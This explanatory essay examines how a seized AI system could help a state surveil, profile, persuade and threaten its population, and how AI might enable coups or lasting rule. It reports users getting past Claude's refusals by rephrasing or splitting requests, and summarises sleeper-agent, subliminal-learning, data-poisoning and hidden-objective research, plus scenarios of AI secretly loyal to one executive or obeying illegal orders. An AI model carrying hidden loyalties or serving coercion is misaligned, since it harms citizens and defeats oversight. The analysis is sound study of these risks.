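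Some rulers prefer their agencies to compete. Saddam Hussein kept several security services in Iraq that watched one another as well as the population, so that no single service could easily overthrow him. A ruler with the same fear might give two services their own copies of an AI system, although the second copy would give foreign spies another place to steal it from.

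## How far could such a system let a state coerce a population?

Mass coercion means making a whole population obey through surveillance, threat, manipulation or force. A state that attempts it has to collect information about people, read it, pick out those who might resist, persuade or frighten them, and punish those who resist anyway. AI has greatly reduced the work of reading this information. It has helped much less with punishment, which still depends on police officers, soldiers and officials willing to carry it out.

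### Collecting the data

Phone companies record who calls whom and from where, banks log payments, and cameras film the streets. To use all this, a security service has to connect many separate systems, which normally takes a team of engineers.

In Mali, one person with a Claude subscription apparently did much of the work of a team. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who had Claude write most of a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors all three of the country's mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, texts and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and checks them against the national biometric register. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the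 consultant removed the court-order check from the part of the software that writes a dossier on any phone number.

Anthropic banned the account, but this did not stop the platform, which runs on local computers with a locally installed AI model.

Anthropic is describing its own product and benefits from looking vigilant, and outsiders cannot check most of what it reports. It sees only what people do with Claude, so it knows how the consultant built the software but not whom the Malian service has used it to arrest. Its main claim is still believable, because a company has little to gain from inventing a story in which its product helped a government spy on a whole country.

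Chinese police have collected faces on a similar scale for years. In 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a face-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, as Beraja, Kao and colleagues report in *AI-tocracy* (2023). That is close to the population of the whole province.

Neither project needed a frontier model, and none of the surveillance cases Anthropic describes involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. An agency that seized one of those models could use it without the risk of having its account banned, and could use the model's hacking skills to break into people's phones. It could then read messages that it can't read by tapping the network, because popular messaging apps encrypt them between phones.

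### Reading it

According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of records from East Germany's secret police, Stasi officers in postal uniforms worked in secret rooms at the country's 15 letter-sorting offices, where they filtered all the mail by set criteria. From the 1970s the agency increasingly used machines to open and reseal envelopes, but a person still had to read the letters.

A language model removes that limit. Suppose a country has 50 million adults and each produces 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 English words) a day in messages, emails, posts and transcribed phone calls. That adds up to 200 billion tokens a day. Processing all of it with a model would cost $20,000 a day at $0.10 per million tokens, or $400,000 a day at $2 per million.

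Those were OpenAI's April 2025 prices for input text to the smallest and largest versions of its GPT-4.1 model. Prices change often, and the newest models can cost much more, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. Even at half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper limit RAND gave in 2024, the bill would be $1 million a day. Having the model write a 50-token note on every adult would add $1,000 a day at the small model's output price and $20,000 at the large one's.

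A state that ran its own copy would pay for chips instead. It would have to process about 2.3 million tokens a second, which would take about 116 servers, on the rough assumption that each could process 20,000 tokens a second. The servers could process overnight what people had written during the day.

A person reading 250 words a minute needs 12 minutes to read 3,000 words, so doing the same job with human readers would take 1.25 million people working eight hours a day.

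With the Stasi, East Germany came about as close as any state has to watching everybody using human labour. By 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the German agency that kept its files until 2021. *The Stasi*, a history of the ministry, puts the two groups together at about one in fifty of the country's 13 million adults. In a country with 50 million adults, the same proportions would mean about 350,000 officers and 727,000 informers. At $20,000 a year each, the officers alone would cost $7 billion a year. Reading everything with a model at $2 per million tokens would cost $146 million.

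The comparison makes the AI system look more powerful than it is, because the Stasi did much more than read. It interrogated suspects, broke into flats and guarded buildings. Not all of its informers were spies in the usual sense. According to a history of the Stasi from Germany's federal archive, the Bundesarchiv, just over 90,000 mostly kept watch on their own workplaces, and there were about 30,000 arrangements in which people lent the agency a flat for secret meetings, a telephone or a letterbox. Fewer than 4,000 had the job of infiltrating groups that the Stasi considered hostile. They reported on opposition groups for years while trying to split and paralyse them.

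A model that reads messages can replace the officers in the sorting offices and do much of the workplace surveillance. It could also do some of the infiltrators' work online. Anthropic reports that people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then hold live political conversations with his contacts while posing as him. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not notice. A state could impersonate its opponents in the same way.

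Some security services are already using AI to save labour. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Other Chinese operations in the same report were much smaller. One processed between 15 and a little over 30 foreign news articles a day, which one clerk could have done without AI. None of these cases shows a state reading everything its citizens write.

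### Picking out people

A state that reads everything still has to decide whom to act against. Suppose that 5,000 of the 50 million adults are organising protests, and that a model correctly classifies 99% of the organisers and 99% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Everyone else | 499,950 | 49,495,050 | 49,995,000 |
| Total | 504,900 | 49,495,100 | 50,000,000 |

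The model finds nearly all the organisers, but it also flags 1% of everybody else, who outnumber the organisers 9,999 to one. So only about 1% of the people on the list are organisers. The list would be of very little use to a court that wanted to punish only the guilty. If one officer needed a day to look into each name, a team of 1,000 would need 505 working days to check them all.

The state could test the flagged people again to remove those flagged by mistake. A model could read a full year of messages from everyone on the first list for about $1.5 million, at $2 per million tokens. If this second test were also 99% accurate and its mistakes were entirely independent of the first test's, it would leave about 4,900 organisers and 5,000 others. But the two tests would probably share some mistakes. A model may mistake a novelist writing about a revolution for an organiser however many times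 it reads her messages.

A government that rules by fear may not mind that nearly everybody on the list is innocent. It wants people to believe that resistance is dangerous and obedience is fairly safe. In the example, an organiser has a 99% chance of ending up on the list and anyone else has a 1% chance, so giving up organising makes a person much safer and the threat works. It would stop working if the model became much less accurate. If the model flagged 60% of organisers and 50% of everyone else, people would gain little by obeying.

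Such a government may not regard the other 499,950 people as innocent. According to DW, a joke about the head of state or a letter with a Western stamp was enough to arouse the Stasi's suspicion. An agency like that would want a model that flagged people for jokes.

Mistakes still matter to the government, because if half a million obedient people lose their jobs, their relatives and colleagues will learn that obedience did not protect them. The government could choose a milder penalty, such as refusing passports, but that would frighten people less.

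Fear also makes people's words a poorer guide to what they think. According to the Bundesarchiv history, East Germany could not get reliable information about its own citizens because it punished disagreement, so people spoke very cautiously and hid their real convictions. In June 1953 the secret police, the Stasi, failed to warn the party leadership of a workers' uprising. The Stasi built up its large network of informers partly to prevent another surprise, but it was surprised again in 1989. In 1991 the economist Timur Kuran argued that the revolutions in eastern Europe had astonished almost everyone because so many people had concealed what they thought. A model trained to recognise organisers from what people said when they spoke freely would become less accurate as they grew more careful.

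The real cases so far involve much smaller lists. Anthropic reports that an Iranian security organisation used Claude to analyse 155,216 Twitter posts and picked out 39 opposition accounts. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, out of a population of about 90 million. In China, a user linked to a police academy got Claude to name ten private citizens for what the security services call "control". This can mean intercepting people on their way to file a complaint or summoning them for a coercive talk. Claude had refused a similar request earlier but complied when the user rephrased it. Anthropic does not say how often these systems picked the wrong person, and the agencies may not know.

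### Persuading and threatening

A state may prefer to change people's minds rather than punish them, because punishment is expensive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

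Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the control chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points more than the control. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had started out against the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

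The AI won largely by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received two four-hour coaching sessions. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity, so the effect extends to people's actions as well as their survey answers.

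These effects are large for a short chat, but they fall far short of obedience. The participants had agreed to take part and had no reason to fear the chatbot. Somebody who distrusts the government may not read what its chatbot writes. On the other hand, participants averaged fewer than three conversations each, while a state could start one with every citizen every day and forbid anyone to argue the opposing case. The experiments did not test the effect of such a campaign.

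It is also unclear how much a state would gain by adapting its arguments to each person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg's group found only small effects in 2025. If the 2025 result is typical, a detailed file on every citizen would not make propaganda much more convincing.

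Such a file would be much more useful for threats. Anthropic describes a Chinese operation, probably the work of a contractor, that searched messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people with money troubles, separated families or weakening loyalties who might be recruited to inform on Uyghur fighters in Syria. It looked for targets with relatives still living in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could reach them. The person running it did not speak Arabic, so Claude wrote the recruitment messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in, though it refused several requests, including one for covert interrogation. The Chinese religious affairs unit kept files with an entry for each target's *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handle", meaning something the state could use against them.

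At GPT-4.1's output price, it would cost about $800 to write each of the 504,900 flagged people a 200-token message naming a friend they had met and a job they might lose.

A threat can coerce people only if they believe it. In January 2014, people near the protests in Kyiv received a text message telling them they were on record as participants in a mass disturbance. Whoever sent it needed only the phones' locations. The protests went on, and President Viktor Yanukovych fled the country the following month.

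### Enforcing

The best evidence that AI helps a state keep order comes from Chinese police purchases of face recognition between 2013 and 2019. Beraja and colleagues matched 28,023 contracts between public security bodies and AI firms with 9,267 reports of unrest from a database of world news. When unrest in a prefecture (an area that usually includes a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

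This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police do not control. When protests are breaking out around the country, a thunderstorm can change whether people in a particular city join them. The researchers estimated how much unrest the weather would normally produce, then checked whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI.

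Where police had bought one standard deviation more AI, weather that tends to bring unrest had about a quarter less effect on protests. Where they had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half, although cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no significant effect either, which counts against the explanation that well-run cities simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

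The basic estimate for AI alone is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, but it meets the usual 5% standard when the study controls for income, population and government revenue together. The police also chose where to buy AI, so some other difference between prefectures may explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. The technology they studied is also old by now, and although it could recognise faces in a crowd, it could not read what people had written.

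Reducing the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter is useful to a government, but it falls far short of controlling a population. The study also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. AI changed what the police did, but they still needed officers to confront people in person.

A state can impose some penalties with hardly any police. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, in central China, used a Covid health app against people who might protest because they had lost access to their savings in local banks. The officials turned the health codes of 1,317 depositors red, which barred them from trains and public buildings. A few officials did this from their offices without arresting anyone, though staff at stations and doors had to check the codes. The city disciplined five officials after a public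 outcry. Hundreds of depositors still protested in July, and men in plain clothes beat them.

Violence is harder to automate, but some people are trying. Anthropic found a team of Russian freelancers using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. A small language model on each drone could choose a target, including a person, and trigger the explosion without human approval. The team had tested the software in simulation and on circuit boards, and the practice targets were in Ukraine. Such drones are still far from being able to police a city, which requires controlling millions of people while keeping most of them alive.

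### Why sceptics expect it to fail

Sceptics first object that the data would be incomplete, because people talk face to face, pay in cash and borrow one another's phones. Serious organisers know better than most how to stay out of a database. A state can treat missing data as suspicious, and Lakana 360 flags people who use encryption or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides what they do online. But if one adult in ten uses such tools, there would be 5 million suspects in the example country, ten times as many as the model flagged.

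People also learn to evade whatever method a state uses. Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 massacre in Beijing, to get past keyword filters. A language model would probably detect the meaning from context, so AI does make some old tricks useless. In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper, so there were no words to censor. Surveillance helped police trace some of them through their phones and detain them afterwards, but it didn't stop the protests from spreading. Within weeks, the government dropped most of the Covid restrictions that had set them off.

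The most serious difficulty for the state is that it needs people to enforce its orders. Stead and Hobbs point out that ordinary people have kept some influence over their rulers because rulers needed their labour, military service and cooperation. The Stasi was largest in its last years, and it had informers throughout the opposition. Yet when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces did not shoot. Citizens occupied the Stasi's offices in Erfurt on 4 December, and a crowd stormed its Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. The Stasi knew who many of its opponents were, but this didn't help once nobody would use force against them.

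The Stasi's informers could walk away. According to the Bundesarchiv history, many did so in the 1980s by telling a friend or a pastor what they were doing, which made them useless as spies. A model cannot leave like this, but it can refuse requests. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the same user had more success by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. An agency that held the model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing.

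The strength of the sceptics' case depends on what the state wants. A government that only needs to stop people from organising can tolerate missing data, wrong guesses and some reluctant police officers. It has to make coordination risky enough that most people don't try, and the Chinese results suggest that even older AI helps with that. Getting everyone to obey all the time would take far better information and far more enforcement than any state has had. The Stasi's history is reassuring only while machines cannot replace soldiers and officials.

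### Would it be slavery?

The most alarming version of the claim is that AI could let a state enslave its population. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery in international law as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". An owner can use a thing, profit from it, lend it, sell it or destroy it.

No state today legally recognises that one person can own another, so to decide whether someone is enslaved, courts look at how much control another person has over them in practice. In the 2002 case of Dragoljub Kunarac, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia listed signs of enslavement that include control of movement, measures to prevent escape, threats, psychological control and forced labour.

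AI could help with several of these. Cameras and phone records make it easier to control where people go and to catch those who run away. But a citizen who is afraid to criticise the government is oppressed without being a slave if she still chooses her own job, home and husband. To enslave a population in the legal sense, a state would have to use its people roughly as an owner would, for example by assigning them work they could not leave.

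States have come close to this without AI. In 2016 a UN commission of inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that officials in Eritrea had committed the crime of enslavement, largely because the country's compulsory national service has no fixed end. Hundreds of thousands of Eritreans have fled abroad. AI could realistically make such slavery worse by helping a government find deserters and watch its borders, which could stop many of the people who now escape. The evidence does not show that AI could bring slavery to a country with courts, a free press and open borders unless somebody removed those first.

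The philosopher Philip Pettit's concept of domination fits the danger better. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is dominated, and so unfree, when somebody else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an order, but the slave lives by his permission and has to keep him in a good mood.

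By this standard, an intelligence service would dominate the population as soon as it could read everybody's messages and ruin anyone it chose, with no court or parliament able to stop it. It would not have to punish anybody. Many people would watch what they said in case it punished them, as East Germans did in front of colleagues.

Some philosophers think this standard is too easily met. Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a person whose master will almost certainly leave him alone has lost little of it. Pettit's view can also seem to imply that every country with an army dominates its citizens, since the army could always turn on them. Pettit answers that power counts as domination only when the people subject to it do not control it, so an army that answers to an elected parliament and independent courts does not dominate them, however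 well armed it is.

The disagreement matters less in practice than it may seem, because nobody can be confident about how likely an unchecked agency is to interfere, and its next director may be less kind than the present one. On both views, the danger grows when a state removes the checks on a system that can already watch everyone. The consultant in Mali did this by changing the software so that it writes a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order.

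## How could control of one system become lasting rule by a few people?

Control of an AI system could become lasting rule if the system did the work that rulers now need other people to do. Soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse an order, leak it or turn on whoever gave it, and this has ended many dictatorships. A ruler who gave orders to machines instead would have fewer people to fear. The rule would also have to survive the ruler's death, worn-out equipment and competition from other states.

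### Why rulers have needed other people

In 1741 the philosopher David Hume observed that a Roman emperor could treat his subjects like animals but had to persuade his own guards. In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, Svolik (2012) explains why the guards are hard to manage. Police and security agencies handle everyday repression, but they cannot stop tens of thousands of protesters. A dictator facing protests that large needs the army, but an army with the weapons and privileges to save him can also remove him.

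*Contracting on Violence* (Svolik, 2013) describes three possible outcomes between a ruler and the army. A ruler who rarely needs the army can keep it weak and out of politics. A ruler who faces an enormous threat from the population has to give the army whatever it wants. In between, the ruler and the army bargain by testing how far the other will go, and sometimes one of them goes too far. Svolik predicts that armies will intervene most often in this middle range, and his data on military interventions support the prediction.

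A leader can lose power whether the army is weak or strong. Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept his army small and poorly equipped. When protests overwhelmed his police, the army's chief of staff defied an order to help the police, and Ben Ali fled in January 2011. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that would have given the army a bigger role in rural schools. The army's chief, Fulgencio Batista, had Congress impeach Gómez. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and that almost half involved the military.

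Security agencies have a similar hold over the rulers they protect. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models how agents who are supposed to stop opponents from organising can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense. In an extreme case in October 1979, Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's Central Intelligence Agency, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. Kim had few troops, and the army arrested him within hours. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who ran the military's own security agency, led the murder investigation. He took control of the army that December and became president the next year.

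Rulers try to protect themselves by promoting people who would lose power with them. According to Svolik, Saddam Hussein filled Iraq's security services with men from his home town, Tikrit, and Syria's Assad family favoured Alawis, its own religious minority. Syria's army fought for Bashar al-Assad for more than 13 years after the 2011 uprising, but in late 2024 most of it stopped fighting, and he fled within two weeks.

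### Machines loyal to one leader

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. They mean AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They estimate that a developer could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if such systems were as efficient as a human brain. They acknowledged in April 2025 that AI was far from having these capabilities, so their argument describes what might happen if it develops them.

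In the simplest scenario, a leader gets the state's AI systems to put his orders above everything else. Governments start replacing staff with AI to save money, and armies do so because their rivals are. A president who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to ask that military systems obey him. The developers train the systems to follow both the law and the president, but don't specify which takes priority if they conflict. When the president gives an illegal order years later, the systems carry it out.

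Some of this rests on evidence. Rulers do choose their guards for loyalty, and coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way, so a plotter would not need a fully automated army. The idea of a robot army is still conjecture. Forethought cites an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1, but the price hardly matters until robots are able to control a crowd in the street.

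Automating government offices would take much less than building a robot army, and it is a more believable danger for the next few years. An official told to audit only the opposition's donors can refuse or call a journalist, but a model trained to obey its user would probably do neither. Governments also have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce obscure laws against his opponents and ignore everyone else's violations.

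### Secret loyalties

Forethought thinks that if an AI system is secretly loyal to somebody, that person will most likely be an executive at the company that built it, because executives control how models are made. The executive could replace human researchers with obedient AI and tell it to build the loyalty into the next model. Each model would then build the same loyalty into its successor until one of them ran military equipment, and nobody but the executive would need to know.

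Researchers have tested small pieces of this chain. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one method mainly taught the models to hide it better. Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), used a model that liked owls to generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to like owls, but only if both had started from the same or a very similar model.

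A habit triggered by a date is much simpler than loyalty to a person, which would have to guide a system through situations nobody foresaw. No public experiment has produced models that stayed loyal to a person over several generations and could organise a coup.

An inspector's chance of finding a hidden aim may depend on how much access they have to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. This was one exercise with one hidden aim, but it suggests that a ministry that buys AI as an online service would struggle to check whose interests the AI serves.

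### Exclusive access

A small group could also gain power by having far better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and to shrink faster if governments merge projects for security. Fewer people within each developer would have full access to its models, because the most dangerous abilities would be restricted and AI would replace many of the researchers who now use them.

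Restricting access to powerful AI is already normal. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved their models' strongest hacking skills for selected users. They had good reasons, so such restrictions are hard to oppose even though they concentrate power. It is much less certain that better AI could give a small group enough power to overthrow a government.

A few people could use an AI system to seize power by convincing soldiers that their coup will succeed. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues, largely from the history of coups in Ghana, that officers tend to join whichever side they think will win. Forethought imagines an army whose officers mostly rely on the same AI adviser, which plotters hack so that it tells all of them the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would not require robots, but the officers would have to trust the adviser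 more than they trusted their colleagues.

The main paths that Forethought describes depend on the evidence to very different degrees:

| Path to power | What the plotter would need | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering loyal machines to seize the capital | Autonomous forces that obey one person | Small forces have carried out coups; a force made up of robots is conjecture |
| Activating secretly loyal machines | A hidden loyalty that passes military testing | Simple hidden behaviours survive safety training; the rest is conjecture |
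| Hacking the army's machines | Much better hacking than the defenders, and widely shared flaws | AI can find unknown flaws; taking over an army is conjecture |
| Building an army in secret | AI that designs weapons, and factories without workers | Conjecture at nearly every step |
| A conventional coup, or gradual removal of checks | Better advice, propaganda or surveillance | More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010; how much AI would add is uncertain |

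These dangers can combine. An executive with exclusive access to the best research AI could use it to insert a secret loyalty that nobody with weaker tools could detect.

### What an intelligence service could obtain

An intelligence service could get exclusive access most easily, because it has secure computers, staff with clearances and a lawful reason to keep other people out. If it had a model without safeguards, it could limit use to a dozen people, and most legislators and judges would not know what the model could do. Forethought worries that company executives might hide how capable their best systems are, and an intelligence service would do this routinely.

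A service that held the weights could also try to retrain its copy of the model to serve its director, and use it instead of human analysts. This would remove some of the people most likely to expose abuse. In 2013, for example, NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. But replacing analysts with an obedient model would not give the service control of the army.

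To do that, the service would have to plant a secret loyalty in systems that other institutions use. This is the hardest of the three to achieve and would give the service the most power. It could try by recruiting an engineer, secretly owning a supplier, as the CIA did with Crypto AG, or tampering with the training data. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase. An outsider may therefore be able to plant a simple trigger with little effort, but loyalty is a much more complex behavior than producing gibberish.

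Secrecy creates problems for the service too. If only a few people are allowed to examine the model, mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. A dozen people can use the system to help plan a coup, but running a country would require giving access to thousands of officials or machines, and any of those officials might reveal the secret.

It also matters who the service works for. If it works for an elected government and obeys the courts, control of its AI passes to the next government when voters choose a new one. The main danger then is that a later government inherits the system and does not want to leave office.

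A service that works for one leader is more dangerous, because AI could give him secret information while making him less dependent on his spy chief. Forethought describes a scenario in which a head of state brings all frontier AI under his control, uses it to win elections and prosecute opponents, and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power. He then declares an emergency and eventually dissolves the legislature. Most of these steps have precedents, such as Hitler's use of a fire at the German parliament in 1933 to obtain emergency powers. AI would mainly make such a plan easier to carry out.

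A service acting for itself usually lacks soldiers. In August 1991 Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, helped lead a coup against President Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers in the KGB's own Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Better intelligence would not have let the plotters take the building without willing troops. A service with exceptional hacking skills could get round this problem only if the army had machines it could hack to do the soldiers' work.

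### What would make such rule last

Taking power is easier than keeping it for generations. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan concludes that succession was the main reason totalitarian states, which try to control nearly all of life, did not last longer. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though millions of people starved under them. Their successors were less willing to accept the harm that total control caused. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping began to free China's economy.

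Caplan attributes much of this to the outside world. High officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and some lost faith in their own system. A state can cut itself off, but then it stops learning from others and falls behind. A totalitarian world government would avoid both problems because there would be no other countries to compare it with or for it to fall behind.

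He gives a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. The figure falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not shrink, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. Control of cheap genetic screening for personality changes his estimate much less, to 3% if parents have it and 10% if governments do. These are one economist's guesses, as he makes clear, but they show how much of his worry concerns world government.

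Caplan expected better surveillance to add little, because these regimes were already safe from the public. They failed to detect sceptics inside the ruling party. AI might help find them, since a model could read decades of an official's messages, although an ambitious official would learn to write carefully. A ruler might also be able to do without an heir by leaving AI systems in charge with his instructions.

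In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a regime run with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, could last for millions of years. People age and change their minds, but a computer can store a set of goals exactly, along with the AI that interprets them. If many copies of this AI ran the government, they could check one another and restore any copy that had changed. If AI also did the policing and fighting, there would be no human soldiers to rebel.

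Keeping several copies of the regime's goals makes them less likely to be lost. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in any year. A single copy would almost certainly be corrupted within 1,000 years. If the regime kept three copies and restored them every year to whatever at least two of them agreed on, the chance of losing the original goals over the same period would fall to about 26%. With five copies, restored by the same majority rule, it would be about 1%. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the safeguard would not work against a saboteur who could change them all at once. A machine might also interpret a perfectly stored instruction differently from how the dead ruler would have wanted.

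Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about the argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called his own earlier discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* is more careful, but it shows at most that very long rule is technically possible, which is little help in judging how likely it is.

### Can one holder stay ahead?

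Exclusive access to an AI system gives power only until others can get a similar one, and recent leads have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI ability into one index, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

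Open models may be further behind the leading models than public tests show. *How far behind are open models?* compares these tests with private ones and suggests that they understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from private testers running open models through companies that serve them badly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint British and American test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 set a record for open-weight models at offensive hacking but remained well behind the leading American models.

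Comparisons of released models also leave out models that developers are still using only internally. According to Forethought, developers already use some models for months before releasing them, so an agency with access to an unreleased model would have a longer lead than these figures indicate.

Forethought's main reason to expect a longer lead is that AI could take over AI research. Suppose the leader automates its research first and speeds up, while the follower continues at today's pace until it automates its own. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be at that point, in months of progress at today's pace.

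| Speed of the leader's AI-run research | Follower starts 4 months behind | Follower starts 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 4 | 8 |
| Twice as fast | 8 | 16 |
| Ten times as fast | 40 | 80 |

If the follower then speeds up just as much, it will still reach each new level of ability four months after the leader. But with research ten times as fast, four months will bring as much progress as more than three years do today. The gap in ability could therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

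The follower might catch up sooner by stealing the leader's model or copying its methods. The leader's speed-up might also be small, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments and extra researchers would have to wait for them. In 2008, Caplan doubted that whoever made a breakthrough could keep a monopoly long enough to dominate the world. The short leads of 2026 support his view, but they do not establish what would happen once AI did all the research.

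A short lead in AI does little to protect a government's own citizens, because the government might be able to control them even with an older model. Citizens can download open-weight models too, but they don't have data centres or a police force.

### What could still end it

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways totalitarian states end. A regime run by machines would also need electricity, spare parts and new chips. Stead and Hobbs report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A government that lost access to them would have to rely on ageing machines, but it could stockpile chips, and older ones might be good enough for watching its own people. A regime that controlled the factories, or had built its own, would be much harder to cut off from new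 equipment.

Institutions can also stop a leader before he secures his position. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within hours, lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end it. Some soldiers had been slow to act against them. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, testified that Yoon had phoned to ask him to help round people up, and that the head of military counterintelligence had asked him to track politicians' locations. Hong did not help. Yoon denied ordering the arrests.

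South Korea's parliament prevailed partly because people hesitated. A service whose AI could already find anyone's phone would not have needed Hong's cooperation. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards. But it thinks some leaders would seize power only if it looked easy, so even imperfect obstacles could prevent some attempts.

Other states are a weaker check than Caplan suggests. He expected the neighbours of an isolated totalitarian state to overwhelm it eventually. But one family has ruled North Korea since 1948, passing power from father to son twice, even though the country is far poorer than South Korea. Its nuclear weapons also make any attempt to overthrow the regime extremely dangerous. North Korea shows that one family can rule a country for generations without advanced AI if it accepts that the country will be poor and isolated.

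Ruling the world would be much harder. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change, and that no totalitarian state has come close. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a sceptic asks how such a system could plausibly last more than a hundred generations. One reply suggests that a world government might genetically engineer people to be docile. That is conceivable, but the regime would first have to survive long enough to raise those people.

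Inside the country, a ruler would still have to fear the engineers who could change the AI. They would have the same kind of leverage as an army that can both protect a dictator and remove him. He could try to replace them with AI too, but then nobody could tell him whether the system was still loyal.

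## Would a seized system obey the agency that took it?

A seized AI system would probably carry out most requests, because developers train their models to help whoever is using them. But it might refuse an order because of how its developer trained it, pursue a task by means that nobody had authorised, or serve another party because someone had tampered with it. An agency that held the weights could prevent many refusals. Tampering would be much harder to deal with, because the agency might never discover it.

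### What the agency could change, and what it could not check

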